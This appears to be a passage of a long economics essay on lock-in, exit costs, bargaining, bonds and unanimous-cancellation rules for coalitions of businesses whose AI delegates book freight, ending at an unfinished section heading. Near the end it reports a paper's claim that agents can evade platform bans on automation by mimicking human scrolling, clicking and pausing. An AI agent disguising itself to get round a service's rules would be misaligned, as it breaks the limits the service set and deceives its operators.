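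Nobody owns QWERTY, so nobody can take advantage of how hard it is for typists to switch by charging them more. Typists with a poor keyboard lose only speed, about a tenth by Norman's estimate. But if a coalition has an operator, the operator can worsen its terms, and a locked-in member could lose almost as much as her whole exit cost.

The history of typewriters also shows that a format can lock in users without locking them in to the company that introduced it. Makers of rival machines stayed in business by offering QWERTY. The group of 50 could likewise adopt the booking formats of Ana's coalition, so that her delegate had less to relearn. The coalition would then not be hard to displace, even though its formats would be.

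### Delegating to AI as a kind of lock-in

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, applies Arthur's reasoning to people who hand work to AI systems. Some users check what they get, and others accept it almost without looking. Hila argues that careful users may feel forced to stop checking, because they fall behind when most people around them work faster. Errors then spread and people lose the skill to notice them, although each person has acted sensibly. Hila calls this sociotechnical lock-in. The equation is

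*U* = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *r* × *n*,

where *U* is what a user gets from a way of working, *n* is the number of people who work that way, *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take and *r* is the gain from doing as others do. Hila's addition to Arthur is that *P* changes with *n*.

Hila specifies that quality always falls as more people delegate, but then writes that it may rise at first. A larger problem with the equation is that *r* × *n* grows without limit, while quality cannot fall below zero. Suppose that *P* starts at 0.9, *C* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.001. The first user gets 9. Once there are more than 9,000 users, each gets more than 9 even if every answer is wrong. To avoid this, the gain from doing as others do would have to level off. In Arthur's analysis, rival technologies can share a market when that happens.

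Dividing quality by effort also favours delegation from the start. Unchecked work that succeeds 80% of the time and takes one hour scores 0.8, while checked work that succeeds 95% of the time and takes two hours scores 0.475. Delegation scores higher without any early accident, so this would not be path dependence. The formula also counts a failure as zero rather than as a loss. If a wrong booking cost Ana five times what a right one earned, unchecked delegation would lose money and checking would be worth the second hour.

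Hila describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by not checking, whatever the others do. In Arthur's model, the best choice depends on what others have chosen. If people mainly want to work as others do, a large enough group that starts checking will draw in the rest. In a prisoner's dilemma it won't, so rules with penalties are necessary, such as the audits and disclosure requirements that Hila discusses. Which description fits depends on the sizes of *P*, *C* and *r*, which Hila does not estimate.

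The idea that quality may fall as a group grows is still useful for coalitions. If 200 delegates all rely on the same report about a carrier, one error misleads everybody, and a principal who has not compared carriers for years cannot tell whether a rival's rates are good enough to justify switching. Hila thinks that a minority of users who keep checking could prevent the worst outcome. In Ana's coalition, perhaps ten members who kept getting their own quotes would be enough to give the others something to compare with.

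## How long it takes before leaving costs too much

The simple model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how quickly Ana's exit cost might grow and what its growth depends on. It leaves out network value, so Ana's decision does not depend on what the other 199 members do. It also leaves out deposits and penalties, which would raise the exit cost from the first day.

### A model of growing dependence

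Let *T* be the number of months that Ana has been a member, and suppose that her delegate's familiarity with the coalition is worth

*Q* × (1 − e^(−*λT*))

dollars a month to her. *Q* is the most it can ever be worth, and *λ* is the speed of learning. The value rises quickly at first and then levels off. If *λ* is 0.10, the delegate learns roughly a tenth of what remains each month, so it gets halfway in seven months and 90% of the way in 23. Let *Q* be $2,000. In the earlier example the delegate's habits were worth only $350 a month, which was too little to hold her, so imagine that it now handles nearly all of her shipping.

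If Ana moves, the delegate starts again from nothing. Assume that it learns the rival's ways at the same speed. After *t* months there, its familiarity with the rival is worth *Q* × (1 − e^(−*λt*)). If she had stayed, its familiarity with the old coalition would by then have been worth *Q* × (1 − e^(−*λ*(*T*+*t*))). The difference between the two is her shortfall for that month:

*Q* × (1 − e^(−*λT*)) × e^(−*λt*).

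On the day she moves, she loses everything that the delegate had built up. The shortfall then shrinks steadily as the delegate catches up.

Adding up the future months requires a discount rate, *ρ*, because later money counts for less. Let *ρ* be 0.10 a month, which makes a dollar next month worth about 90 cents now. No ordinary interest rate is that high. The figure mainly stands for a chance of about one in ten each month that the comparison stops mattering, perhaps because the two groups merge or a better one replaces both. The discounted shortfalls add up to

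exit cost = *Q* × (1 − e^(−*λT*)) / (*λ* + *ρ*),

because e^(−(*λ*+*ρ*)*t*), summed over all future time, comes to 1/(*λ* + *ρ*). The rival's better terms are worth *g* dollars a month for as long as the comparison matters, which comes to *g*/*ρ*. With *g* at $600, that is $6,000. Setting the two equal gives the date after which leaving no longer pays:

*T*\* = −(1/*λ*) × ln(1 − *g*(*λ* + *ρ*)/(*ρQ*)).

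For Ana, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.6, and *T*\* is about 9.2 months. After that, moving costs her more than $6,000 and she is locked in. Lock-in here happens after a certain number of months and can happen to a single member, whereas in Arthur's model it happens after a certain number of adopters.

### If the delegate learns faster

A delegate that learns faster becomes dependent sooner, but it also recovers sooner after a move. If Ana's delegate learned ten times as fast, with *λ* at 1, it would know nearly everything about the coalition after three months. It would learn the rival's ways equally quickly, so her exit cost would never exceed about $1,820, and she would never be locked in.

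| Speed of learning (*λ*) | Months to learn half | Highest possible exit cost | Ana is locked in after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 35 | $16,670 | 22 months |
| 0.05 | 14 | $13,330 | 12 months |
| 0.10 | 7 | $10,000 | 9.2 months |
| 0.20 | 3.5 | $6,670 | 11.5 months |
| 0.25 | 2.8 | $5,710 | never |
| 1.00 | 0.7 | $1,820 | never |

With these numbers, lock-in takes at least about nine months however fast the delegate learns, and it doesn't happen if the delegate can learn half of what there is to know in just under three months or less. In Kellogg's model, drilling crews needed about seven weeks to regain half of a year's gain, so they would avoid lock-in.

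The result depends heavily on the discount rate. Relearning is a temporary loss and better terms are a lasting gain, so a patient principal should usually accept the loss. At Ana's original speed of 0.10, she is never locked in if *ρ* is below about 0.043, which corresponds to a comparison that matters for about two years on average. In general, lock-in through relearning alone requires that

*Q*/*g* > 1 + *λ*/*ρ*.

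When *λ* and *ρ* are equal, as they are here, Ana's exit cost can exceed her gain from leaving only if her familiarity is worth more than twice the rival's advantage. It is worth 3.3 times as much. If the rival offered $1,000 a month instead of $600, the ratio would be exactly two, and her exit cost would approach the gain without ever exceeding it.

### What cannot be hurried

The reassuring part of this model rests on the assumption that the delegate learns the second coalition as fast as it learned the first. Suppose instead that it learned Ana's present coalition at a speed of 1 but would learn the rival's at 0.2. Her exit cost is then

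*Q*/(0.2 + *ρ*) − *Q* × e^(−*T*)/(1 + *ρ*),

which passes $6,000 after one month. This is much worse than slow learning in both places, because the delegate becomes dependent within weeks and would then need many months to recover.

Relearning might be slower for ordinary reasons. The rival has a quarter as many members, so a new delegate would see fewer bookings to learn from. The old coalition may have let newcomers read its full history, while the rival shows them only a summary. A delegate also has to wait for some events before it can learn from them. It can't find out how a group shares space in the autumn rush until autumn, no matter how much faster than a person it reads.

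Dierickx and Cool (1989) argued in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* that firms have to build up their most important resources over time because they cannot buy them. One barrier to imitating such a resource is what they called time compression diseconomies, meaning that it costs more to build the same thing faster. *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage* derives this from diminishing returns to effort. For example, if quadrupling a team only doubles its speed, finishing in half the time costs twice as much. AI might soften these diminishing returns by making effort cheap, but some things, such as aging a whisky for twelve years, cannot be sped up by any amount of effort.

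A track record is the clearest example for a coalition. Suppose the group lowers Ana's monthly fees by $50 for each month she has paid on time. After eight months she pays $400 a month less than a newcomer. The rival would start her at zero and reward her at the same pace, so she would never catch up. Two years after switching, her record would be 24 months long instead of 32. She loses $400 in every month that the comparison lasts, which is worth $4,000 in total. Each month of membership therefore adds $500 to her exit cost.

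| Months of membership | Slow learning (*λ* = 0.10) | Fast learning (*λ* = 1) | Fast learning plus a track record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2,590 | $1,730 | $3,230 |
| 6 | $4,510 | $1,810 | $4,810 |
| 9 | $5,930 | $1,820 | $6,320 |
| 12 | $6,990 | $1,820 | $7,820 |
| 24 | $9,090 | $1,820 | $13,820 |

With the track record included, even the fast learner's exit cost passes $6,000 after about 8.4 months, and it keeps rising while the cost of relearning levels off. Faster AI therefore makes the relearning part of Ana's exit cost small, but it does not by itself protect her from lock-in, because some things, like the track record, still take calendar time to rebuild.

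*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar distinction for business software. Companies used to stay with an accounting or payroll system because switching took so much labour, but agents can increasingly do that labour from start to finish. The paper predicts that lock-in will survive where customers cannot take their interaction history with them, or where their trading partners refuse to move.

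The track record might bind Ana less than estimated here. If both coalitions stopped adding to the discount after eight months, she would catch up within eight months of moving. Her lost discounts would then be worth about $1,250 instead of $4,000 and, with a fast-learning delegate, her exit cost would level off at a little over $3,000. The rival could also accept a certified copy of her record, and it has a strong incentive to do so because that would win her over. If the number of dealings is what counts, a delegate that makes a thousand small trades a week could earn a good reputation in two weeks. But Ana's containers take weeks to arrive, so a record of safe deliveries would build slowly however fast the agents compute.

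Dorri and Zwick expect leaving a personal assistant to become psychologically as well as practically harder once it holds years of intimate disclosures and relationship troubles. An importer is unlikely to grow attached to its delegate in this way, but someone who has confided in an assistant through a divorce might well do so, and quickly transferring the old conversations to a new assistant may not remove that attachment.

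### Why a sensible principal waits

The model so far assumes that Ana knows what the rival's offer is worth, but in practice the terms may improve or disappear. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied a firm deciding when to enter or leave a market whose price moves unpredictably. If prices were certain, a firm should close once the price fell below its running costs by more than the interest on the cost of closing. Dixit showed that under uncertainty the firm should hold on at lower prices than that, and that a firm outside the market should wait for a higher price than the simple calculation suggests before it enters. Between the two trigger prices, a firm stays in the market if it is already there and stays out if it is not. Economists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. In Dixit's numerical examples it was significant even when the costs of entering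 and leaving were small.

The reason is that a firm that acts now gives up the chance to act later with better information. Suppose the rival's advantage to Ana will turn out to be either $900 or $300 a month, with equal probability, and she will learn which in a month. The average is still $600. She has been a member for six months and her delegate learns at a speed of 0.10, so leaving now costs her $4,510, and she expects to come out ahead by $1,490. Waiting a month raises her exit cost to $5,030. If the news is good, she then leaves and gains $9,000 − $5,030, or $3,970. If it is bad, she stays and loses nothing. Half of $3,970, discounted for a month, is about $1,790, which is about $300 more than she expects from leaving now.

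During about the first five months of her membership, Ana should leave at once, because the rising exit cost outweighs the value of the news. After that she should wait for the news, although by the simple calculation she should leave at any time up to 9.2 months. If the news is good, she can still profitably leave until about her 23rd month.

There is also a standard formula for a decision of this kind when the gain wanders at random, with no trend, and the move is final. Leaving pays once the monthly gain reaches

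*ρC* × *β*/(*β* − 1), where *β* = ½ + √(¼ + 2*ρ*/*σ*²).

*C* is the exit cost, held constant here, and *σ* is the typical monthly change in the gain. With an exit cost of $6,000 and no uncertainty, Ana should leave if she would gain more than $600 a month. If the gain typically changes by 10% a month, she should wait until it reaches $750, and if it changes by 20%, about $935.

So a member who turns down a slightly better offer may be neither careless nor trapped, and the rival could win her by guaranteeing its terms for a year, without raising its average price. A one-month trial membership would also work, if her present coalition allows her to belong to both groups during that time.

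### The skills that Ana stops using

Before she had a delegate, Ana compared carriers herself and knew what a container from Vietnam should cost. After two years of leaving this to software, she may no longer know. Her skill can erode while the delegate's grows, which makes it harder for her to go back to working alone.

In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) modelled this for a whole population. Each person works either alone or with AI. People who work alone earn an amount equal to their skill, which lies between 0 and 1, while people who use AI earn a benefit *b* whatever their skill. Skill rises toward 1 with practice and falls toward 0 with reliance on AI. From time to time, each person looks at a randomly chosen peer, and the more that peer earns, the more likely the person is to copy them.

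A population of experts takes up AI only if AI does better than expert work (*b* above 1). If skills never eroded, people would give it up as soon as *b* fell below 1. With erosion, a population that relies on AI returns to independent work only if *b* falls below about 0.32, at the model's standard settings. People who try to return start with almost no skill, earn little, and usually go back to AI before they recover. If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold rises to 0.49, so returning becomes easier. The speed of forgetting doesn't affect the threshold.

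Lambiotte then asked how long a temporary advantage must last to leave people stuck. In simulations of 10,000 people, *b* began at 0.6, where few used AI. He raised it to 1.2 for a limited time, as a period of low prices might, and then returned it to 0.6. When the advantage lasted 15 time units, usage fell back in all 20 runs. At 16 units it stayed high in 30% of runs, and from 17 units on it stayed high in all of them. If people reconsider their habits about once a week, this threshold is roughly four months. Where usage stayed high, most people ended up earning about 0.6, though with practice nearly all of them could have earned close to 1.

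The critical duration depends on how fast people forget. It was 37 weeks at the slowest rate Lambiotte tried and 11 weeks at the fastest. It also rose to about 24 weeks when fewer people experimented at random, because usage then spread more slowly. He did not fit the model to data, so the four months are an illustration, like Ana's 9.2. The people in his model also copy one another without looking ahead, so they never consider the skill they are about to lose, whereas someone who knew the danger could keep practising.

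There is some evidence that real skills erode. Lambiotte cites one study that found deskilling among experienced endoscopists after routine AI assistance, and another that linked habitual use of satellite navigation to a decline in spatial memory. These studies measure skill loss, but they do not show that people then found it too hard to stop using the technology.

Ana would be switching coalitions, not giving up AI, so Lambiotte's result applies to her only indirectly. Her own skill determines how well she could manage without any coalition, which limits how bad her terms can get before she leaves for good. If she can no longer judge the rival's $600 for herself, the offer is more uncertain to her, so she has more reason to wait.

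Two of the model's findings are good news for Ana. In a variant where AI produces better results for more skilled users, the range of benefits over which a population could get stuck shrank by about four fifths at the strongest setting tested. A delegate that shows Ana several quotes and uses her judgment to choose among them would keep her knowledge valuable in the same way. The model also found that two populations with the same average skill, each with 70% of people using AI, could end in opposite states depending on who held the skill. Skill had about three times as much effect on the outcome when its holder still worked alone as when they used AI. This supports the suggestion that a few members of Ana's coalition should keep getting their own quotes.

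### How often people look for something better

Many business contracts renew once a year, and that is when most owners ask whether to stay. If Ana's delegate learns at a speed of 0.10, the first renewal comes almost three months too late, because leaving would then cost her $6,990 and gain her only $6,000. A quarterly review would give her three chances to leave while the gain still exceeded the cost, though at nine months she would be only about $70 ahead. Uncertainty makes waiting attractive from about the fifth month, so the best time to look hard at rivals is before then.

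A renewal date only helps people who use it. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Bank Competition and Inattentive Depositors* (2026) reports that a typical American checking or savings account stays in use for about eight years. Most closures follow a move, a death or another life change, and only 17% involve a customer who reports leaving for better terms at another bank. If about one in eight accounts closes each year, about 2% of accounts a year close for that reason.

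The summary is based on *Dynamic Competition for Sleepy Deposits* (Egan, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2025), which used records of account openings and closures at more than 900 banks and found that between 5% and 15% of depositors open a new account each year. If importers joined new coalitions at that rate, between 4% and 12% of them would do so within Ana's 9.2 months.

Egan and colleagues describe depositors as alternating between sleep, when they do not consider other banks, and waking, when they do. They estimate that banks' markup, which is 0.68% of deposits a year, would be 0.32% if nobody slept. A bank has less reason to offer good rates when few customers are awake to notice, but each customer it wins is worth more because they stay longer. The researchers estimate that sleepiness helped banks on balance, especially those with high costs or poor service. A coalition that serves its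 members badly would presumably also benefit most from their inattention.

Studies of health insurance have found similar results. Abaluck and Gruber (2022) found in *When Less is More* that the average school district employee in Oregon could have saved $600 by switching to a cheaper health plan. Those who did switch were excessively likely to choose a plan listed close to their old one on the comparison sheet. For California's insurance exchange, Saltzman, Swanson and Polsky (2021) estimated in *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* that inertia cost 44% of the average premium.

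Researchers infer that percentage from families' behaviour, so it covers everything that makes them stay, including hassle, distrust and not having looked at alternatives, and not just fees and paperwork. Ana may have some of this reluctance too. If she acts as though moving costs an extra $1,000, she stops being willing to leave after 6.9 months instead of 9.2.

However, she has more reason than a depositor to pay attention. Sleepiness raises the markup by 0.36 percentage points, or $36 a year on a balance of $10,000, while the rival's terms are worth $7,200 a year to her. NBER notes that customers move business accounts and large accounts more often, which suggests that people shop around more when they have more to gain. Someone whose delegate only plans meals and books train tickets would gain much less from a better coalition and would probably behave more like a depositor.

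More frequent reviews can also harm others. Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, studied a large firm that had changed its employees' insurance options, and found substantial inertia. He estimated that a policy nudging people into better choices would help individuals choose better but make adverse selection much worse. In adverse selection, people who are cheap to insure leave a generous plan, its price rises for those who remain, and more of them leave. Saltzman and colleagues also found that removing inertia makes adverse selection worse. A freight coalition could suffer in the same way if the members with the most predictable cargo also reviewed their membership every quarter. A rival could attract those members most easily, and the members they left behind would pay more for the same containers.

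## Commitments, and the terms a coalition can impose on members who cannot afford to leave

Ana's exit cost matters even when no rival offers her something better. Whoever sets the coalition's terms can make them worse, and she will stay until the harm to her exceeds her exit cost.

### Good terms first, worse terms later

Farrell and Klemperer explain the pattern with a two-period model, shown here with invented numbers. Two freight coalitions are equally good, and each operator spends $3,000 a year on serving a member. Ana needs a coalition for two years. Neither operator can commit to a second-year price, and switching coalitions after the first year would cost her $2,000.

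In the second year the rival cannot charge less than $3,000 without losing money, so moving would cost Ana at least $5,000 in all. Her own operator can therefore charge her just under $5,000, which is an example of hold-up. But both operators expected that $2,000 profit, so each was willing to lose up to $2,000 in the first year to get it, and competition between them drove the first-year price down to $1,000.

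Over the two years Ana pays $6,000, the same as she would pay if moving were free. She doesn't need to foresee the second price, because the operators foresee it, and that is enough to lower the first. Farrell and Klemperer call this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. A familiar example is a bank that gives presents to people who open an account.

The price swing is smaller in a longer relationship, because Ana could take a newcomer's bargain elsewhere every year. In a version of the model that lasts many years, new operators can enter freely and each member has a 90% chance of still needing a coalition a year later. Ignoring interest, newcomers pay $1,200 for their first year and established members pay $3,200 a year. Established members pay only $200 a year above cost, which repays the $1,800 first-year discount over an average of nine such years.

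### How much worse Ana's terms could get

By the exit-cost formula, leaving after 12 months costs Ana about $6,990 if her delegate learns at a speed of 0.10. Suppose the rival is now exactly as good as her coalition. If her terms worsen by *w* dollars a month for as long as the comparison matters, she loses a total of *w*/0.10, or ten times *w*. Leaving is worthwhile only if that loss exceeds $6,990, so the coalition can worsen her terms by up to about $700 a month before she leaves. If the rival were already $600 a month better, the coalition could worsen them by only about $99 a month.

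By then, her delegate's familiarity with the coalition is worth about $1,400 a month. No one can take more than half of that from her, because she could eventually rebuild the familiarity with the rival.

The $700 figure also holds only if Ana expects her terms to get no worse. If she expects them to keep worsening as her delegate learns more, she will leave sooner. An operator who always charged as much as she would bear could then take only about $400 a month at the one-year mark, rising toward $1,000. In today's money, that rising charge and a steady $700 both add up to $6,990.

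On her first day her exit cost is zero, so by the same calculation, what she later pays above cost must equal the discounts she gets at the start.

| Months of membership | Monthly value of the delegate's familiarity | Monthly fee compared with the operator's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 below |
| 3 | $520 | $480 below |
| 7 | $1,010 | about equal |
| 12 | $1,400 | $400 above |
| 24 | $1,820 | $820 above |

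On this schedule, Ana is $1,000 a month better off at every stage, counting both the familiarity and the fee. This extends the two-year example over a whole membership. She would have little reason to complain, though she would have a strong complaint if the operator charged the later fees without having given the early discounts.

### Bargaining with a weaker alternative

An operator can take the whole $700 only by making Ana a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If they bargain, she keeps part of it. The standard model is Nash bargaining, in which each side gets its outside option plus a share of what the deal adds.

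Suppose Ana's membership creates $3,000 a month in total, a rival would give her $2,000, and the coalition would lose nothing else if she left. If moving were free, her staying would create $1,000 more than her leaving. Split equally, that would leave her with $2,500. An exit cost of $6,990 is equivalent to about $700 a month, so her outside option falls to $1,300. Staying now creates $1,700 more than leaving, and her half brings her to $2,150. She has lost $350 a month although the coalition is as productive as before.

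In general, Ana gets

(1 − *w*) × *d* + *w* × *S*,

where *d* is her outside option, *S* is the total and *w* is now her bargaining weight, the share of the added value that she can claim. If her weight is a half, she bears half of any fall in her outside option. If it is a tenth, which may be more realistic for one importer facing an operator with 199 other members, she bears nine tenths of it and loses $630 a month. The people with the least bargaining power therefore depend most on being able to leave.

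Heitzig uses the same rule in his model of how groups sign and cancel agreements. In one of his examples, three identical players contribute to a common good. Each gets 2.5 without any agreement and 4.5 if all three sign together. If A and B sign first, they get 3 each, while C gets 4.5 because it benefits from their extra effort without making any of its own. When C joins later, the three divide the additional 3 equally, so C ends up with 5.5 and the others with 4 each. The total is 13.5 whether C signs with the others or after them, and C gets more by signing later only because it had a better alternative when it signed.

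### Who would collect

A company that runs the coalition for profit is the most obvious candidate. It could raise Ana's fee, or keep the fee the same and spend less on the service. Farrell and Klemperer point out that sellers can exploit locked-in customers through low quality as easily as through high prices, and that a promise about price doesn't prevent this if quality is hard to write into a contract. For example, an operator might keep its fee fixed for years while accepting commissions from slow carriers.

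The other members could collect too, if they vote on how to divide costs. They would gain little by singling out Ana, since $700 shared among 199 people is about $3.50 each. But if a bloc of 150 members took $400 a month from each of the other 50, they would get about $133 each. The bloc's members are locked in as well, though, and any of them might be in the minority next time, so most would probably prefer a fixed formula that only a very large majority can change.

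The third possibility is the founders. Farrell and Klemperer explain that when a product gains value as more people use it, sellers compete hardest for the early users, because their choices influence everyone else's. Later users then pay for the early users' bargains. In the two-year example, Ana paid the high price but had also received the discount. If she instead joined as the 150th member because the other 149 were already there, the discount may have gone to the first twenty members, perhaps as free membership for life or a share of the fees.

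A rule that everyone pays the same fee would give Ana some protection while the coalition needs newcomers, because raising the common fee would put them off. It would protect her less once the coalition had stopped growing. Many shops charge one price because they cannot tell old customers from new ones. A coalition can, since its records show when each delegate joined, and delegates can negotiate each member's terms separately. Without an equal-fee rule, Ana is in the situation where Farrell and Klemperer find the bargain and the rip-off easiest to see.

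### When competition for newcomers does not pay members back

Farrell and Klemperer argue that competition for new members often fails to return the whole profit that operators later make from them. They accept that it returns all of it in the simplest models, but they argue that those models mislead. In such a model, if a member who has stayed a year is worth $6,990 to an operator, rival operators bid for newcomers until they have given that profit away in advance.

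One reason is that introductory prices have a lower limit. The schedule above begins $1,000 a month below cost. If serving Ana costs $300 a month, the operator would have to pay her $700 a month to join, and people with no cargo would sign up for the payments and leave when the payments stopped. An operator who charged nothing at first but never paid anybody could offer only about half of the $2,500 in early discounts that the schedule requires, and would keep the other half, about $1,200 per member.

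Operators may also spend the expected profit on advertising and sales staff. They then earn no more than they would without switching costs, but the members are worse off. Other operators may be short of cash or unwilling to risk it. The rival group of 50 would have to pay for a year of discounts before it collected anything, and it might fail during that year.

Charging old and new members the same price protects old members from paying more than new ones, but it can also weaken competition. A coalition with many locked-in members keeps its fee high (the fat-cat effect), so a smaller rival needs to undercut that fee only slightly. Farrell and Klemperer describe models in which even a firm with no locked-in customers profits this way, although the products are identical apart from the switching cost.

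The effect of switching costs on prices depends on what newcomers expect. If they believe a price cut will last, switching costs make them more eager to take it, because they will benefit for years, and prices fall. If they think the price will soon return to normal, a cut attracts fewer of them. They may even treat a cut as a warning, since a group that wins many members now will have more reason to exploit them later. Farrell and Klemperer consider the last two cases more plausible and conclude that switching costs usually raise prices.

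Even when competition returns every dollar to members, the timing can cause waste. Members pay too little at first and too much later, so in the early months they ship goods that are hardly worth shipping, and later they hold back goods that are worth shipping.

The evidence on profits is weaker than the theory. In 2006 Farrell and Klemperer knew of no convincing evidence from real markets that switching costs raise profits, though a laboratory experiment supported the idea. The later study of bank deposits also suggests that they do, since inattentive customers roughly doubled the banks' markup, but it measured inattention as well as the cost of moving.

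### Why members agree to be bound

Despite these risks, people have good reasons to join a coalition that deliberately makes leaving expensive. Suppose the coalition promises a carrier forty full containers a week through the autumn. The carrier turns other customers away to keep the space, and if some members drop out, the rest have to make up the shortfall or pay for it. Each member is safer when the others have something to lose by leaving, so each may be willing to put up something of her own that she would lose if she left.

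Williamson explains why nobody has to impose such safeguards. A supplier who makes a specialized investment without protection adds a premium to the price. For example, if one booking in ten fell through and cost the carrier $2,000, it would need to charge about $220 more on each of the other nine. Members who put down a bond, a sum they lose if they break the promise, can ask for that premium back, so they gain by offering the bond before the carrier demands one. Williamson's list of safeguards also includes sharing information that the other side can check, agreeing on an arbitrator, and, at the extreme, putting both businesses under one owner.

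He assumes that most people do what they say most of the time, and that the temptation to break an agreement grows with the stakes. AI delegates may also leave for no good reason. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* reports 2,400 trials in which older models (GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3) formed groups and could switch between them at no cost. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, 58.4% of the arrangements were stable, meaning that no agent preferred to be in another group. A prompt designed for the task raised this to 73.2%. When two groups were close in value, agents chose between them almost at random. Current models may be more consistent, but a member who has reserved cargo space in reliance on somebody else's delegate would still want a bond.

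Shared debts work similarly. If 200 members borrow $400,000 for a warehouse, each owes $2,000. If 40 then leave without paying, the other 160 owe $2,500 each, and every departure gives the next member more reason to go. Requiring members to pay their share before they leave prevents this. The rule is fair, but it also means Ana has to find $2,000 in the same month that her new delegate is making its first mistakes.

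The same devices that protect Ana from the other members also make her easier to exploit. A $5,000 bond that she loses on leaving would raise her exit cost after a year to about $12,000, and her terms could then worsen by $1,200 a month instead of $700. An operator could offset this by posting its own bond, which it would lose if established members ever paid more than newcomers, and it might even profit from doing so. Farrell and Klemperer cite a 1990 model by Holmes in which a monopolist whose customers must spend money before they can use its product charges more than it would if it could commit itself in advance.

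### A bond in working software

Ethereum, a public payment network, relies on bonds of this kind. The computers that keep its records, called validators, each lock up at least 32 ether, the network's currency. They forfeit nothing by leaving, but they have to wait. An upgrade in May 2025 limited departures to 256 ether every 6.4 minutes, or about 57,600 a day. That September, validators with more than two million ether were waiting to leave, and clearing that queue takes more than a month at that pace.

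Validators forfeit stake for cheating, such as signing two contradictory records. Under the same upgrade, a validator that did this alone lost about 1/4,000 of its stake at first, plus some income while the rest stayed locked for 36 days. The penalty grew with the number of others caught at around the same time, and if together they held a third of all the ether at stake, they lost everything.

The separation is useful for a freight coalition. The coalition could use Ana's bond to cover broken promises, such as cargo she committed but didn't ship, and return it in full if she left after keeping her promises. Waiting six weeks for a $5,000 bond would cost her about $25 in interest at 4% a year. That is far less than losing the bond, but the delay could still be a problem if she needs the money to join the rival. The wait is also longest when many members want to leave at once, probably because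 something has gone wrong with the coalition.

### Leaving alone or only with everybody's consent

A stronger safeguard is a rule that nobody may leave unless the others agree. Unlike a bond, which has a fixed price, this rule lets the others charge whatever they choose for their consent. If leaving would be worth $6,000 to Ana, they could hold her up for nearly all of it.

Heitzig's model, published in August 2026, compares unanimous consent with unilateral cancellation. An agreement in the model can contain smaller ones, as when two groups of countries that have already linked their carbon markets sign a wider agreement. Everyone an agreement covers must sign it. If a smaller agreement ends, every larger one that contains it ends too, because one of its signatories no longer exists. Under the unanimous rule, everyone in the outermost agreement must consent to a cancellation.

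Once a coalition of everyone forms, it is permanent under both rules. Under unanimity, this is because the full coalition produces the largest total, so no alternative can make every member better off, and at least one member will always refuse to end it.

The result for the unanimity rule covers every possible full coalition, including those the players would never have formed themselves. Under the unilateral rule, Heitzig proves permanence only for coalitions that the players chose to enter. The difference would matter if a company enrolled its customers' delegates in a coalition by default. Under the unilateral rule, a member who disliked the arrangement might be able to end it, while under unanimity a single satisfied member could keep everyone in.

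Whether a full coalition forms at all is harder to settle. Heitzig proves that one does with three players, apart from some unlikely ties, and also when players care little about the future. Patient players are the difficult case because they lose almost nothing by waiting, so each can hold out for a better share. Software that can make a new deal every few seconds has the same effect as patience. Heitzig shows that, under some further conditions, very patient players do reach full agreement if they divide long-term gains and can cancel the agreement only by unanimous consent.

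He therefore advises designers of AI agents to require unanimous cancellation where they can. States cannot easily bind themselves in this way, but software can hold deposits in escrow or run an agreement through a shared program that no single party controls.

Heitzig warns that the model behind this advice leaves out private information, mistakes and changes in circumstances, so in it "an agreement that is hard to leave is never a trap". Being unable to leave does no harm in the model because nobody ever has a new reason to go. Ana could easily have one, for example if she started buying from Mexico instead of Vietnam or found out that the coalition's preferred carrier loses containers.

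Hold-up cannot occur in the model either. The members fix the division of gains when they sign, so nobody can offer good terms first and worse ones later. Heitzig says he would relax this assumption first. Cancelling an agreement in his model ends it for all its members, so the model leaves out the move Ana would actually make, which is to leave while the others carry on. The model also doesn't allow a member to stay but stop doing her part, as people who cannot leave often do. An arrangement that is efficient for its members may be a cartel from everyone else's point of view, and Heitzig notes that his results do not distinguish the two.

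A rough calculation shows how the risk of a change in circumstances can outweigh the benefit of the consent rule. Suppose the rule reassures carriers enough to save Ana $100 a month, but each month there is a 2% chance that her business changes and membership begins to cost her $1,500 a month. If she could not leave, she would then lose about $15,000 at the discount rate used earlier. The risk therefore costs her about $300 a month, three times what the rule saves. If she could instead buy her way out for $3,000, the risk would cost $60 a month and the arrangement would be worth having. Ana should therefore ask for a fixed exit price before she joins, while the coalition still has to compete for her.

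## Whether capable AI makes leaving cheaper

Much of Ana's exit cost is office work. Somebody has to copy her records, reconnect her accounts, learn the rival's booking forms and check that nothing went missing. If AI agents could do all of that in an afternoon, leaving might become practical even if the coalition's rules stayed the same.

### The argument that switching costs will collapse

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that capable AI makes leaving cheaper. They divide work by whether anyone can measure the result. Moving a payroll to a new system is measurable, because the company can check whether the records arrived and the staff were paid. Agents can do this kind of work at a cost that falls as computing gets cheaper. An agent could translate the old records into the new format, test the connections, and run both systems side by side until the new one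 was stable. They expect the switching cost to fall toward zero wherever it consists of this labour.

They do not expect the same where leaving depends on other people. An agent can copy a person's list of contacts to a new network, but it cannot make the contacts follow.

The argument depends on the customer being able to get her data out and on the old provider letting her agent in. The paper expects platforms to resist, for example by limiting how fast an agent can work or by banning it in their terms of service. It describes such bans as hard to enforce, because an agent can scroll, click and pause as a person does. Platforms may therefore demand proof that a human is present. Ana's position would then depend on whether the law treats her agent as Ana herself or as an automated visitor.

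The argument also assumes that somebody can check the result cheaply, but the paper's own main thesis is that the cost of doing work with AI falls much faster than the cost of checking it, which depends on human time. Suppose that moving Ana's business takes 40 hours of office work at $50 an hour, plus eight hours of checking at the same rate. The move costs $2,400. If an agent did the office work for $20, the cost would fall to $420, nearly all of it for checking. Further progress in AI would then save little more unless it also made the checking quicker. The paper makes a similar point about payroll, where it predicts that companies will stay with a provider more because mistakes in tax filings are expensive than because moving is laborious.

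### Half a million lines of code in eleven days

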